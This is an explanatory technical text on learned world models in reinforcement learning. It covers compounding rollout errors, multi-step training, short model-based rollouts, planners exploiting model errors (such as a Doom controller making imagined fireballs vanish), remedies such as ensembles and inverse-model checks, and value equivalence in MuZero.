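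The bound is often far too pessimistic because it applies the largest possible stretch at every step. One step of the cart with friction can stretch the distance between two states, measured over position and speed together, by a factor of 1.5. The bound on the error after 20 steps is therefore about 980, while the actual error is about 12. A speed error causes a position error, but later steps do not amplify that position error. Errors can also partly cancel. The bound is exact in some cases, such as a system that multiplies a single number by L at each step and a model that always adds ε too much. The bound also treats the actions as fixed, but a search may select the actions for which the model's errors are large.

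In a chaotic system, small differences grow by some factor at each step on average, so even a perfect model fails if its starting state is slightly wrong. If the factor is 2, a starting error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten steps. The error eventually levels off if the system stays within a limited region, but by then the forecast is useless for predicting the individual trajectory.

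Contact between objects can have a similar effect in a single step, since a tiny difference in position can determine whether a gripper catches a block or misses it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such abrupt changes, hidden information, and branching futures as reasons long rollouts remain brittle.

### Training a model to recover from its mistakes

In *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, Talvitie (2014) used a small golf game to show how rollouts become inaccurate. The agent sees 20-by-3-pixel black-and-white images and has to hit a ball at the right moment. The ball knocks down a wall, bounces back and forth, and then has to cross a pit while a sliding cover is over it. The model predicts each pixel from the pixels around it in the last two images. It can predict perfectly with a neighbourhood nine pixels wide, but a neighbourhood seven pixels wide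 sometimes doesn't contain enough information to predict whether the ball is about to bounce.

In a rollout, the narrower model eventually draws a stray black pixel next to the ball. No real image contains such a pixel, so the model's next predictions are arbitrary, and the picture soon becomes unrecognisable.

Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, replaces an image in the model's training input with one the model has generated, but keeps the true next image as the correct answer. The model still produces stray pixels, but it learns to remove them. Planning with models trained only on real images did no better than random actions, while planning with models trained with hallucinated replay achieved nearly perfect play. The one-step predictions of the models trained with hallucinated replay were no more accurate, and in one version they were much worse. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based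 Reinforcement Learning* later proved an error bound that ties planning performance more closely to this self-correction than to one-step accuracy.

The method did not help when the neighbourhood was wide enough for perfect prediction, and it slowed learning unless the model first trained on real images alone for 50 episodes. The models were not neural networks, so the experiment is clearer evidence of the problem and the remedy than of how much a recurrent network would gain.

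Randomness is a more serious limit. In the earlier gust example, the model might predict that the cart is blown into the right hole when the recording shows it in the left one. Training on this pair would make the model predict that a cart in the right hole will be in the left hole one step later. Talvitie therefore restricts the method to deterministic environments, allowing only measurement noise that doesn't affect what happens next.

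Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, developed a similar method, Data as Demonstrator. It runs the model along a recording and uses the recorded states to correct its errors. They proved a guarantee linking training error to multi-step error, and reported clear improvements in predicting physical systems and video textures.

A correction of this kind can be wrong when the imagined state is physically possible. If the model places a resting cart at 5.1 and the recording has it at 5, the correction teaches the model that a cart at 5.1 jumps back to 5, although a real resting cart would stay at 5.1. In a related result, Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* that when part of the state is hidden, the numbers in an imagined state may not determine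 the correct next prediction, and one-step training can leave the model's behaviour at that state undetermined.

### Training on several steps at once

A multi-step loss compares a whole rollout with the recording:

L = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ŝₜ₊ₖ − sₜ₊ₖ‖², for k from 1 to K

Each predicted state ŝ is the input for the next prediction. The one-step loss for a linear model has a simple exact solution. But *Data as Demonstrator*, a workshop version of Venkatraman and colleagues' work, points out that the multi-step loss is nonlinear even for a linear model, so training may find only a local optimum.

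In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), training the model on predictions of up to ten steps raised the reward that planners obtained, and was necessary for a high reward on two tasks. It also lowered multi-step error, but planning still failed when the rollout horizon was too long.

Hafner and colleagues proposed a multi-step loss for latent states, called latent overshooting. The ordinary RSSM loss trains the prior only one step ahead. Latent overshooting also starts from states that the encoder inferred two, three or more steps earlier, runs the prior forward without images, and compares the result with the posterior:

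(1/D) Σ_d KL[q(sₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | sₜ₋d)], for d from 1 to D

For predictions of more than one step, training changes the prior to match the posterior but not the reverse. Comparing the two doesn't require generating images, so it takes little compute. Several of the models tested benefited from this training, but the final PlaNet agent with the RSSM did not need it.

A third option is to skip the intermediate states. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a model to output the result of a whole action sequence directly, which led to better action choices than a one-step model. Such a model never takes its own predictions as input, but it has to learn a separate and often harder mapping for each sequence length.

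### When looking further ahead in training helps

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Imperfect Models*, worked out when direct multi-step prediction is worth its extra difficulty for linear systems. With plenty of data, rolling out a one-step model is more accurate if each observation contains the full state. If part of the state is hidden and the model uses only the latest observation, direct prediction can be much better.

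For example, suppose a cart is at rest at a position that varies from run to run around 0 with a variance of 1, and the camera adds noise that also has a variance of 1. The best forecast of any later reading, given only the current one, is half the current reading. A one-step model learns to halve the current reading, but in a rollout it halves its own forecast again at each step, so a reading of 4 leads to forecasts of 2, 1 and 0.5. Separate predictors for each horizon would correctly forecast 2 every time.

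If the one-step model instead trains on two steps together, it learns a factor of about 0.63 and forecasts 2.5 and 1.6. Both forecasts are wrong, but the total squared error is smaller. This is consistent with *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), which found that a weighted multi-step loss is particularly useful when observations are noisy.

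*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026), an extended analysis by Somalwar and colleagues, proves that the compromise always ranks between the other two. When the full state is visible, the one-step loss is best because it uses the fact that the same rule applies at every step, and its training targets contain the noise of only one step. When part of the state is hidden, the order reverses, and more data does not remove the one-step model's disadvantage. The same two rankings appeared in a small nonlinear system.

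These models have no memory. A recurrent network could average many noisy pictures of the resting cart, so it would not need to keep halving its forecast. The analysis therefore suggests that multi-step training should matter most where the hidden state has lost information that the future depends on, although Somalwar and colleagues did not test recurrent networks.

### Many short rollouts from real states

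An agent can also avoid long rollouts. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a descendant of Dyna. MBPO picks states from stored real experience, uses the model to simulate k steps from each under the current policy, and trains the policy on the results. It uses many short rollouts instead of a few long ones, so errors have little time to build up even if the task lasts 1,000 steps.

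Their theory explains what k trades off. The guaranteed real return is the return of this mixed scheme minus a penalty, which simplifies to

2r_max · [ε_π γᵏ/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

where r_max is the largest reward and γ the discount factor. ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. The first term shrinks with longer rollouts because they show more of what the new policy does. The second grows because the model's errors accumulate. Going from no imagined steps to one lowers the penalty only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π.

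Without measuring ε_m, one has to assume it equals the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That is always more than ε_π, so under the theory the model would never be worth using. Janner and colleagues measured how the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data, and this slower growth can justify short rollouts.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as the model-free method it builds on after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies than shorter rollouts did, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

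The best rollout length also differs between states, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to the model's estimated uncertainty. Like DreamerV3, MBPO uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards after the last imagined step. A planner without a value function can't simply shorten its rollouts, because a goal 20 steps away has no effect on a three-step plan.

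### Changing how the model passes errors on

The bound is a reason to keep L small when building a model. Asadi and colleagues found benefits from limiting the sensitivity of neural network models, but *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes a trade-off. A model that is smoother than the real system cannot fit it exactly. The need for memory also limits how small L can be, because a model in which every difference between states fades would lose the position of a parked cart.

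In Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, the transition is restricted in a different way. Their model, SALT, predicts the next latent state z as

z' = A(a)z + b(a)

where the action a determines the matrix A and the vector b. If z is off by δ, the next state is off by A(a)δ plus the new one-step error, whatever z is. How errors spread therefore depends only on the actions. In an ordinary nonlinear network it also depends on the state, so training on some states may not control the spread in others. The cart's own equations have SALT's form, but a camera image does not, so an encoder has to learn latent states for which the form works.

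SALT trains on five-step rollouts. Zhang and colleagues compared it with LeWorldModel, whose transition network is a transformer. Both models used the same type of encoder and the same CEM planner. The table gives the average success rate on four tasks.

| Training | LeWorldModel | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Five-step rollouts | 77.8% | 92.7% |

The new structure alone made little difference, and rollout training lowered the transformer's score, so the gain came from combining the two. SALT's one-step errors were 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as those of the standard LeWorldModel. On Push-T, its rollouts were less accurate for the first four steps but more accurate after that. Over 20 steps, its error grew about sixfold, compared with about thirteenfold for LeWorldModel.

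Smaller rollout errors do not explain all of SALT's gains. Its largest gain, from 67% to 94%, was on a cube-moving task where the two models' rollout errors were similar over much of the horizon. The results also come from one trained model per method and task, and the difference on Push-T, 88.0% against 87.3%, is well within the variation between test runs.

Predicting latent states can reduce this growth in error. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a latent model of a quadrotor drone lost less accuracy when it ran on its own predictions than a model that predicted the drone's state directly.

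### What replanning can correct

With MPC, each new observation replaces the imagined state, so the cart's position error doesn't build up over 20 steps. But the agent still chooses each action from a rollout that contains these errors, and some actions can't be corrected later. Suppose the cart has to reach position 20 and the agent can push it only at the start. The frictionless model predicts that a speed of 1 is enough to get there in 20 steps. The real cart never gets past 9, and the agent can't push it again after observing the error.

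Zhang and colleagues counted how often plans on the cube task looked good in advance but not afterwards. The planner carried out five planned actions before getting a new observation. In 23.3% of LeWorldModel's episodes, the cost predicted after the new observation was more than five times the cost predicted before it, and the agent failed to reach the goal even though the observation had exposed the error. With SALT, this happened in 2.0% of episodes.

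Replanning after every action can make things worse, as with the hand that kept overshooting its target on the rail. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a system that settles when left alone. A controller that replanned at every step with a one-step model of partial observations made the system unstable, and more data did not help. Using direct multi-step predictions kept it stable.

A new observation also corrects errors only about the things visible in it. If a recurrent network's hidden state no longer encodes the correct position of a ball behind a table, a new image of the table does not restore it, and the next plan starts with the same error.

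## Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

The error bounds in the previous section apply to a fixed sequence of actions. A planner, however, compares thousands of sequences and keeps the ones with the best predicted outcomes. A plan can be among them because it is good or because the model overestimates how good it is. Selecting a plan for the second reason is called model exploitation.

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model scores each with an independent error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5, so the highest-scoring plan looks that much better than it is. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. A forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes the paper's example of three equal options, where the expected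 disappointment is 0.85.

The effect is smaller when the plans really differ. If their true values have a standard deviation of s and the errors one of e, the share of a difference in score that is real is, on average,

s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 3 and e = 1, this share is 90%. The best-looking of 100 plans then looks 7.9 better than average but is only 7.1 better. With s = 1, it looks 3.5 better but is only 1.8 better. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their simulations confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values differ more. A planner's search tends to reduce these differences because it discards the obviously bad plans first. The remaining plans are closer in true value, so errors affect their ranking more.

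Under these assumptions, the chosen plan is still no worse on average than a random one. A longer search does harm when the errors are larger for unusual plans. Suppose the cart's wheels grip for pushes up to 2 and spin without moving the cart above that, but no recorded push was larger than 2. The model therefore predicts a position of 2a₁ + a₂ after any two pushes from rest. The goal is position 7. Two pushes of 2 take the cart to 6, both in the model and in reality. For pushes of 2.5 and 2, the model predicts exactly 7, but the first push only spins the wheels and the real cart ends at 2. Switching from the first plan to the second reduces the predicted miss from 1 to 0 but increases the real miss from 1 to 5.

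A planner can exploit the model's mistakes even when the average prediction error is low. If the model's predicted cost is within Δ of the true cost for every plan the planner considers, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2Δ above that of the best plan, because the model can underestimate the chosen plan's cost by Δ and overestimate the best plan's by Δ. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the largest error across these plans, not the average, limits how much a planner can lose. If the error is 0.01 for 99 plans and 5 for one, the average is about 0.06, but the planner may pick the plan that is off by 5.

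### A controller that cheated its world model

The best-known example comes from the recurrent world model mentioned earlier, which Ha and Schmidhuber built in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). An LSTM predicts a mixture of possible next image codes, and a separate controller computes each action as a weighted sum of the current code and the LSTM's hidden state. The controller has only about 1,000 weights, few enough to find with an evolutionary search, which tries many settings and draws new ones near the best.

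In a car-racing game, the controller trained in the real game and used the world model only for its hidden state, without simulating trajectories while driving. It averaged 906 points, compared with 632 for a controller that received only the image code.

For a second task, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the far side of a room in the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The LSTM learned from recordings of random play and also predicted whether the agent would die in the next frame.

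In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. These movements don't work in the real game. The LSTM had learned only an approximation of the game that didn't even keep the number of monsters right, and some movements led it into states where its predictions broke the game's rules. The researchers note that the controller received the model's entire hidden state, which made it easier to find movements that manipulate that state.

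They remedied this by making the imagined game more random. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the probabilities of the outcomes before the program draws one, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the model gives a fireball a probability of 10%, one appears 13% of the time at a temperature of 1.15, 10% of the time at 1, about 1% of the time at 0.5 and almost never at 0.1.

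| Temperature in training | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier agent scored 820. The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were therefore nearly perfect in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training.

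Scores in the model only fell as the temperature rose, so finding the best temperature takes tests in the real game. The agent also never corrected its model with new experience. The Dreamer agents practise in a recurrent model too, but they regularly act in the real environment and train the model on the results, which can expose plans that exploit the model's mistakes.

### High predictions and falling rewards

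A planner that searches for actions directly can exploit a recurrent model in the same way. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM on about 500,000 steps recorded from a simulated chemical reactor while ordinary feedback controllers operated its three valves. They then used gradients to plan 300 steps that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour without exceeding a pressure limit. The plan changed the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the outcome was far from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded the limit.

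In another test, Boney and colleagues tracked the predicted and true reward as a search improved its plan for making a simulated cheetah run, a task that requires six numbers per action. With gradient search, the predicted reward stayed high while the true reward fell. The effect was weaker with the cross-entropy method (CEM). On a cart-pole task, which requires one number per action, neither search exploited the model. They conclude that the problem is worst when actions have many dimensions, and that it is more likely to occur with a more efficient search.

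They countered it with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from short stretches of recorded observations and actions. The planner then maximises

G − α Σₜ ‖g(xₜ) − xₜ‖²

where G is the predicted reward, xₜ a stretch of the plan, g the denoising network and α the weight of the penalty. The network leaves familiar stretches nearly unchanged and pulls unfamiliar ones towards the recordings. For example, if the recorded pushes follow a normal distribution around 0 with a variance of 1 and the training noise has a variance of 0.25, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8. The penalty is then 0.04 for a push of 1 and 0.36 for a push of 3.

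With this penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the feedback controllers. On the cheetah task, after long training and with replanning at every step, gradient search failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. CEM's score rose from 10,955 to 12,967 with the penalty, but both scores have standard deviations of around 3,000, so the benefit is less certain for CEM than for gradient search.

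### When more search makes plans worse

Agrawal and colleagues found that CEM was hardly affected. They planned in a maze with DINO-WM, the transformer model, and compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance in the simulator. The gap between the two grew during gradient search, but there was practically none with CEM.

Tian, Wen and Li (November 2026) showed in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that this depends on the task. Most benchmarks let the planner replan, which can hide a bad search. They instead ran one search per problem and, after every iteration, executed the current plan from the start. In the same kind of maze with DINO-WM, CEM's later plans still solved all 50 problems it had solved earlier. On the Wall task, where the agent has to go through a door into another room, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations. It fell to 0.39 after 30 iterations,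 while the predicted cost kept falling, and was 0.28 after 60.

The researchers also measured how much of the predicted cost difference between two candidate plans was real. On Wall, this share was 85% at iteration 10 and 44% at iteration 20, when the search was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

In tests of thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, the search sometimes solved a problem at one iteration but ended with a plan that failed. In seven combinations, this happened with 14% to 68% of the problems the search had solved. In the other six, it happened with at most 8%. None of the models was a GRU or LSTM, but both search methods, CEM and MPPI, need only a model's predicted costs, so they could also exploit a recurrent model's mistakes.

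Some of these losses may be chance. A problem counts as solved if any of 30 successive plans solved it, so a problem whose plans only barely succeed or fail will often count as lost. When CEM used LeWorldModel to plan how to move a cube, it lost 16% of the problems it had solved, but overall success fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 because later iterations solved other problems. On Wall, the drop is far too large to be chance.

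Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting bad plans so that they could be discarded. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, because the search had already selected plans whose predicted endings look like the goal. The best score based on predictions reached 0.63. The size of the actions also reached at most 0.63 on Wall, and less on the cube task, where most bad plans combine ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicts.

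### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues propose fixing this problem by comparing a plan's actions with its predicted states. A small inverse model estimates the action that would connect two successive predicted states. If the plan contains a different action, the planner adds a penalty. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) introduced this kind of check a few months earlier and reported better planning with four world models on six tasks.

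The models that Tian and colleagues studied predict one state for every five actions, which makes the inverse ambiguous. Suppose each action moves a point by its own amount. The blocks (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) then lead to the same state, and an inverse model trained to name the single actions learns the average over all such blocks, 0.2 for each action. It would charge either block a squared mismatch of 0.8, although both are correct. The sum of the five actions is 1 in both cases, so the new check compares only sums:

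cost = ĉ + λ · (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

Here ĉ is the predicted cost, g the inverse model, ẑ the predicted states, s(aₜ) the sum of the actions in block t, and H the number of blocks. The weight λ adjusts to the spread of the costs and mismatches among the current candidates. On Wall, the success rate after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.76 with the check on sums of actions and to 0.64 with a check on single actions. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

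The table shows the results for all thirteen combinations, without replanning. (For MPPI, the share of lost problems refers to the average plan and the success rates to a sampled one.)

| Task | Model | Search | Success alone | Success with check | Solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
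| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
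| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

Replanning makes the check less important on Wall. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and the second plan brings success to 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. On the cube task, the check still raises success from 0.70 to 0.81.

### A fault in the recordings

The large losses with DINO-WM on Wall come from a mismatch in the released recordings, where one unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half of the real change in position, and the search compensates with actions that are too large. The cart controller in the first section overshot for the same reason when its model halved the effect of every push.

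When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 without any check, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. Further training on the faulty positions barely helped. The model's error on held-out recordings had looked normal, presumably because those recordings contained the same fault.

The fall from 0.56 to 0.39 is therefore better evidence of how a search behaves when the data contain a systematic error than of how it behaves with a well-trained model. Four of the seven badly affected combinations are on Wall. The other three involve LeWorldModel on Reacher and the cube task, where Tian and colleagues report no such fault, so bad labels can't explain every case. The check also helped least on Reacher, where the actions are forces on joints and their effects don't simply add up within a block.

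### What other remedies assume

Remedies differ in what they treat as a sign that a prediction is wrong. Ensembles use disagreement between several models. Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS trains several networks that each predict a distribution over next states. As *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains, the planner samples many possible trajectories for each action sequence and averages their rewards. PETS matched the final performance of model-free agents on several tasks. On the cheetah task, it needed 8 times less experience than one of them and 125 times less than another.

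Averaging an ensemble's predictions reduces the effect of one network's error but doesn't remove it. Suppose four of five networks predict a reward of 0 for a risky plan and the fifth predicts 100. The average is 20, so the risky plan ranks above a safe one for which all five predict 10. Subtracting the standard deviation, which is 40 for the risky plan and 0 for the safe one, puts the safe plan first. The limits of averaging may partly explain why gradient search could still exploit a PETS ensemble in Boney and colleagues' test.

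Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy with a penalty of this kind on a fixed set of recordings. They replace the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy earns at least as much in reality as in the penalised model. In practice, nobody knows the true error, and MOPO estimates it from the variance that its networks predict, so the guarantee may not hold.

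Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a strict cutoff instead. Their model sends the agent to a final state with a large negative reward as soon as it takes an action whose outcome the model can't predict reliably. In practice, an action counts as unknown when any two networks in an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold (*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps if they lead back to familiar states.

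Networks that learned from the same recordings can agree on a wrong prediction. In the wheelspin example, every member of an ensemble might predict that a push of 2.5 works. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors, which raised success to 0.61, compared with 0.76 using their check. If all five learned from the faulty positions, they would have shared the most damaging error.

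Other methods, such as GLean's learned prior and the denoising penalty, keep the plan close to recorded behaviour. They rely on the model being accurate wherever the data are dense. The simplest version clips each action to the recorded range. This would solve the wheelspin problem, but it raised success only to 0.52 on Wall and lowered success on the cube task and TwoRoom. Planners with several levels can also use this idea. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a case in which CEM, searching over long movements as if each were one action, exploited the high-level predictor until a penalty kept the search near the data.

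Agrawal and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning to change the model instead of the search. This narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator, but retraining on the planner's own trajectories did not. The method trains the model to predict the same outcome despite small changes to the state or action, so it assumes that a slightly different action has almost the same result. If the permitted change were large enough, the cart model would learn that a push of 2.5 has the same effect as a push of 2. That is false, but it would remove the reason to choose 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues found that planning gets worse when the changes are too large.

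In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) show a search on Push-T that pushed the latent cost below that of an expert's actions, while its largest action grew to 2.3 times the size of the expert's. Their planner, LEAP, adds a second check of the goal by using a separate network to estimate positions and similar quantities from the last two predicted states. A plan scores well only if both these estimates and the latent state match the goal. On four tasks with LeWorldModel, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials and CEM in 77.5%.

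Most of this gain came from LEAP's other changes. It starts from a plan that a network learned from recordings, refines it with gradients and clips the result. In a smaller test, these changes alone raised success from 77.0% to 91.0%, and adding the second check raised it to 96.5%. The second check uses the predicted states, so it can catch a plan whose latent state only resembles the goal, but not a wrong prediction that matches the goal in both forms. In the wheelspin example, the predicted position would be 7, so the plan would pass. LEAP also needs the goal as a list of numbers, which a robot with only a photograph of the goal doesn't have.

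Comparing actions with predicted states can fail in a similar way. An inverse model trained on pushes up to 2 might recover a push of 2.5 from the predicted movement, so the comparison would show no mismatch. The comparison works when the forward and inverse models make different mistakes. They may often do so, since *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) also found agreement between actions and predicted states useful for choosing plans in robot models that generate both.

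### The cost of caution

Every penalty for unfamiliar plans also penalises the good ones among them. If the cart's wheels did grip at 2.5, a cautious planner would stop at position 6 even though it could reach 7.

With the denoising penalty, Boney and colleagues' agent learned to run within a few episodes, but it stopped improving after about ten and never matched the performance PETS reaches after 300. They attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration. The check on action sums can also reduce performance. It lowered success in five of the six combinations where the search had rarely lost a solved problem, including a drop from 0.67 to 0.52 with JEPA-WM on Push-T. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend using the check only where a planner needs it, which a test on about 50 problems can show. That test requires executing many plans from the same start, which is easy in a simulator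 but much harder with a real robot.

For MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues derive a limit on how much caution can cost. With plenty of data and a perfect search, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ]

where R_max is the largest reward, γ the discount factor and T the time at which the best policy first does something the detector counts as unknown. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.3 if that happens at step 500. If it happens at step 10, the limit is 181 out of a possible 200, which guarantees almost nothing. The detector can also flag actions that the model predicts correctly, because it looks for evidence of accuracy and the recordings may not provide any.

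An agent that can still act in its environment can test the model's predictions. A single push of 2.5 would show whether the wheels spin, and the model could learn from the result. Testing is riskier in a chemical plant or a hospital, where one bad trial can do lasting harm, so a planner there may have to give up some goals it could have reached.

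## What a model can leave out, and why accurate prediction is not enough

A cart model trained only on pushes up to 2 is partial because it covers only some situations. A model can also be partial by leaving out a variable, such as the type of floor, or by predicting only some things, such as whether the cart will arrive in time. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes models that cover only certain combinations of state and action, and models that predict only certain parts of the observation. MuZero's model is partial because it predicts only rewards, values and moves, not the board.

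Some omissions are harmless. If the cart rolls past a wall whose colour changes from day to day, a model can ignore the colour because it affects neither the cart's movement nor the goal. The colour would matter if the goal were, for example, to stop at a red wall.

A model that leaves out a variable affecting friction can be wrong every time. Suppose the cart from the earlier friction example runs on carpet half the days and on ice the other half. On carpet it loses 10% of its speed at each step and coasts 7.9 units, while on ice it loses no speed and coasts 20. A model with no variable for the floor learns an average loss of 5% and predicts 12.2 units every day, which is wrong on both floors. A recurrent network could avoid this error by inferring the floor from how much the cart has slowed so far.

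Training for accuracy can make a small model leave out information that a planner needs. Suppose the goal is to move a cart, and the model can track only one of two predictable quantities, the brightness of the wall, with a variance of 100, or the cart's position, with a variance of 1. Dropping the position adds 1 to the expected squared error and dropping the brightness adds 100, so training keeps the brightness.

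### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging a model by the calculations a planner will do with it. Many planners repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which improves an estimate v of how much each state is worth:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s')]

The policy π chooses the action a, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s'. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same result T_π v in every state, for every π in Π and every v in V.

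Suppose each push moves a cart one position left or right. A faulty model predicts pushes to the right correctly but predicts that pushes to the left have no effect. Let v(x) = x, where x is the cart's position, let γ = 0.9, and let all immediate rewards be zero. At position 2, the policy "always push right" gets an updated value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 under both the true model and the faulty one. The policy "always push left" gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true model and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the faulty one. The faulty model is as good as the true one for an agent that only pushes right, but a planner using it could not find a way to a goal on the left.

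Whether a model's error affects the predicted value also depends on the value function. In the earlier gust example, the cart lands at 4 or 6 with equal probability, and a poor model predicts 5. If v(x) = x, the average value is 5 under both the true dynamics and the poor model. If v is 0 in the holes at 4 and 6 and 1 on the ground between them, the true average is 0, but the model predicts 1.

Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model's capacity is limited, maximising the likelihood of the recorded transitions can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one exists within that capacity. They tested this on two small grid tasks and cart-pole, using data from random actions. They trained limited-capacity models either to maximise likelihood or to match Bellman updates for a chosen set of functions, then learned a policy from each model. Matching the updates generally led to better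 policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero's training follows the same principle. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the resulting model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a simulated moon landing and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total.

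For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew with the horizon, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training covered. The error was also larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and the moon landing, models from early in training made very poor predictions for the policies that the same agents developed later. A search cannot find a better policy unless the model predicts that it is better.

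He and colleagues then searched with the learned model, with and without the policy's suggested moves. Without the suggestions, the search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than with the true model, and it failed completely in the moon landing and Breakout. With them, it did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and the moon landing, but not in Breakout. The suggestions keep the search near familiar actions, where the model's predictions are more accurate. Hamrick and colleagues' results had pointed to a similar effect for MuZero's value estimates.

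These tests were harder for the model than MuZero's normal search. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value function with random rollouts and let the search look up to 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole (the model was trained on 10), 128 in the moon landing (trained on 10) and 32 in Breakout (trained on 5). Without suggestions, the model did best in Cart Pole, where the search went least far beyond its training, so long rollouts may explain part of the failure.

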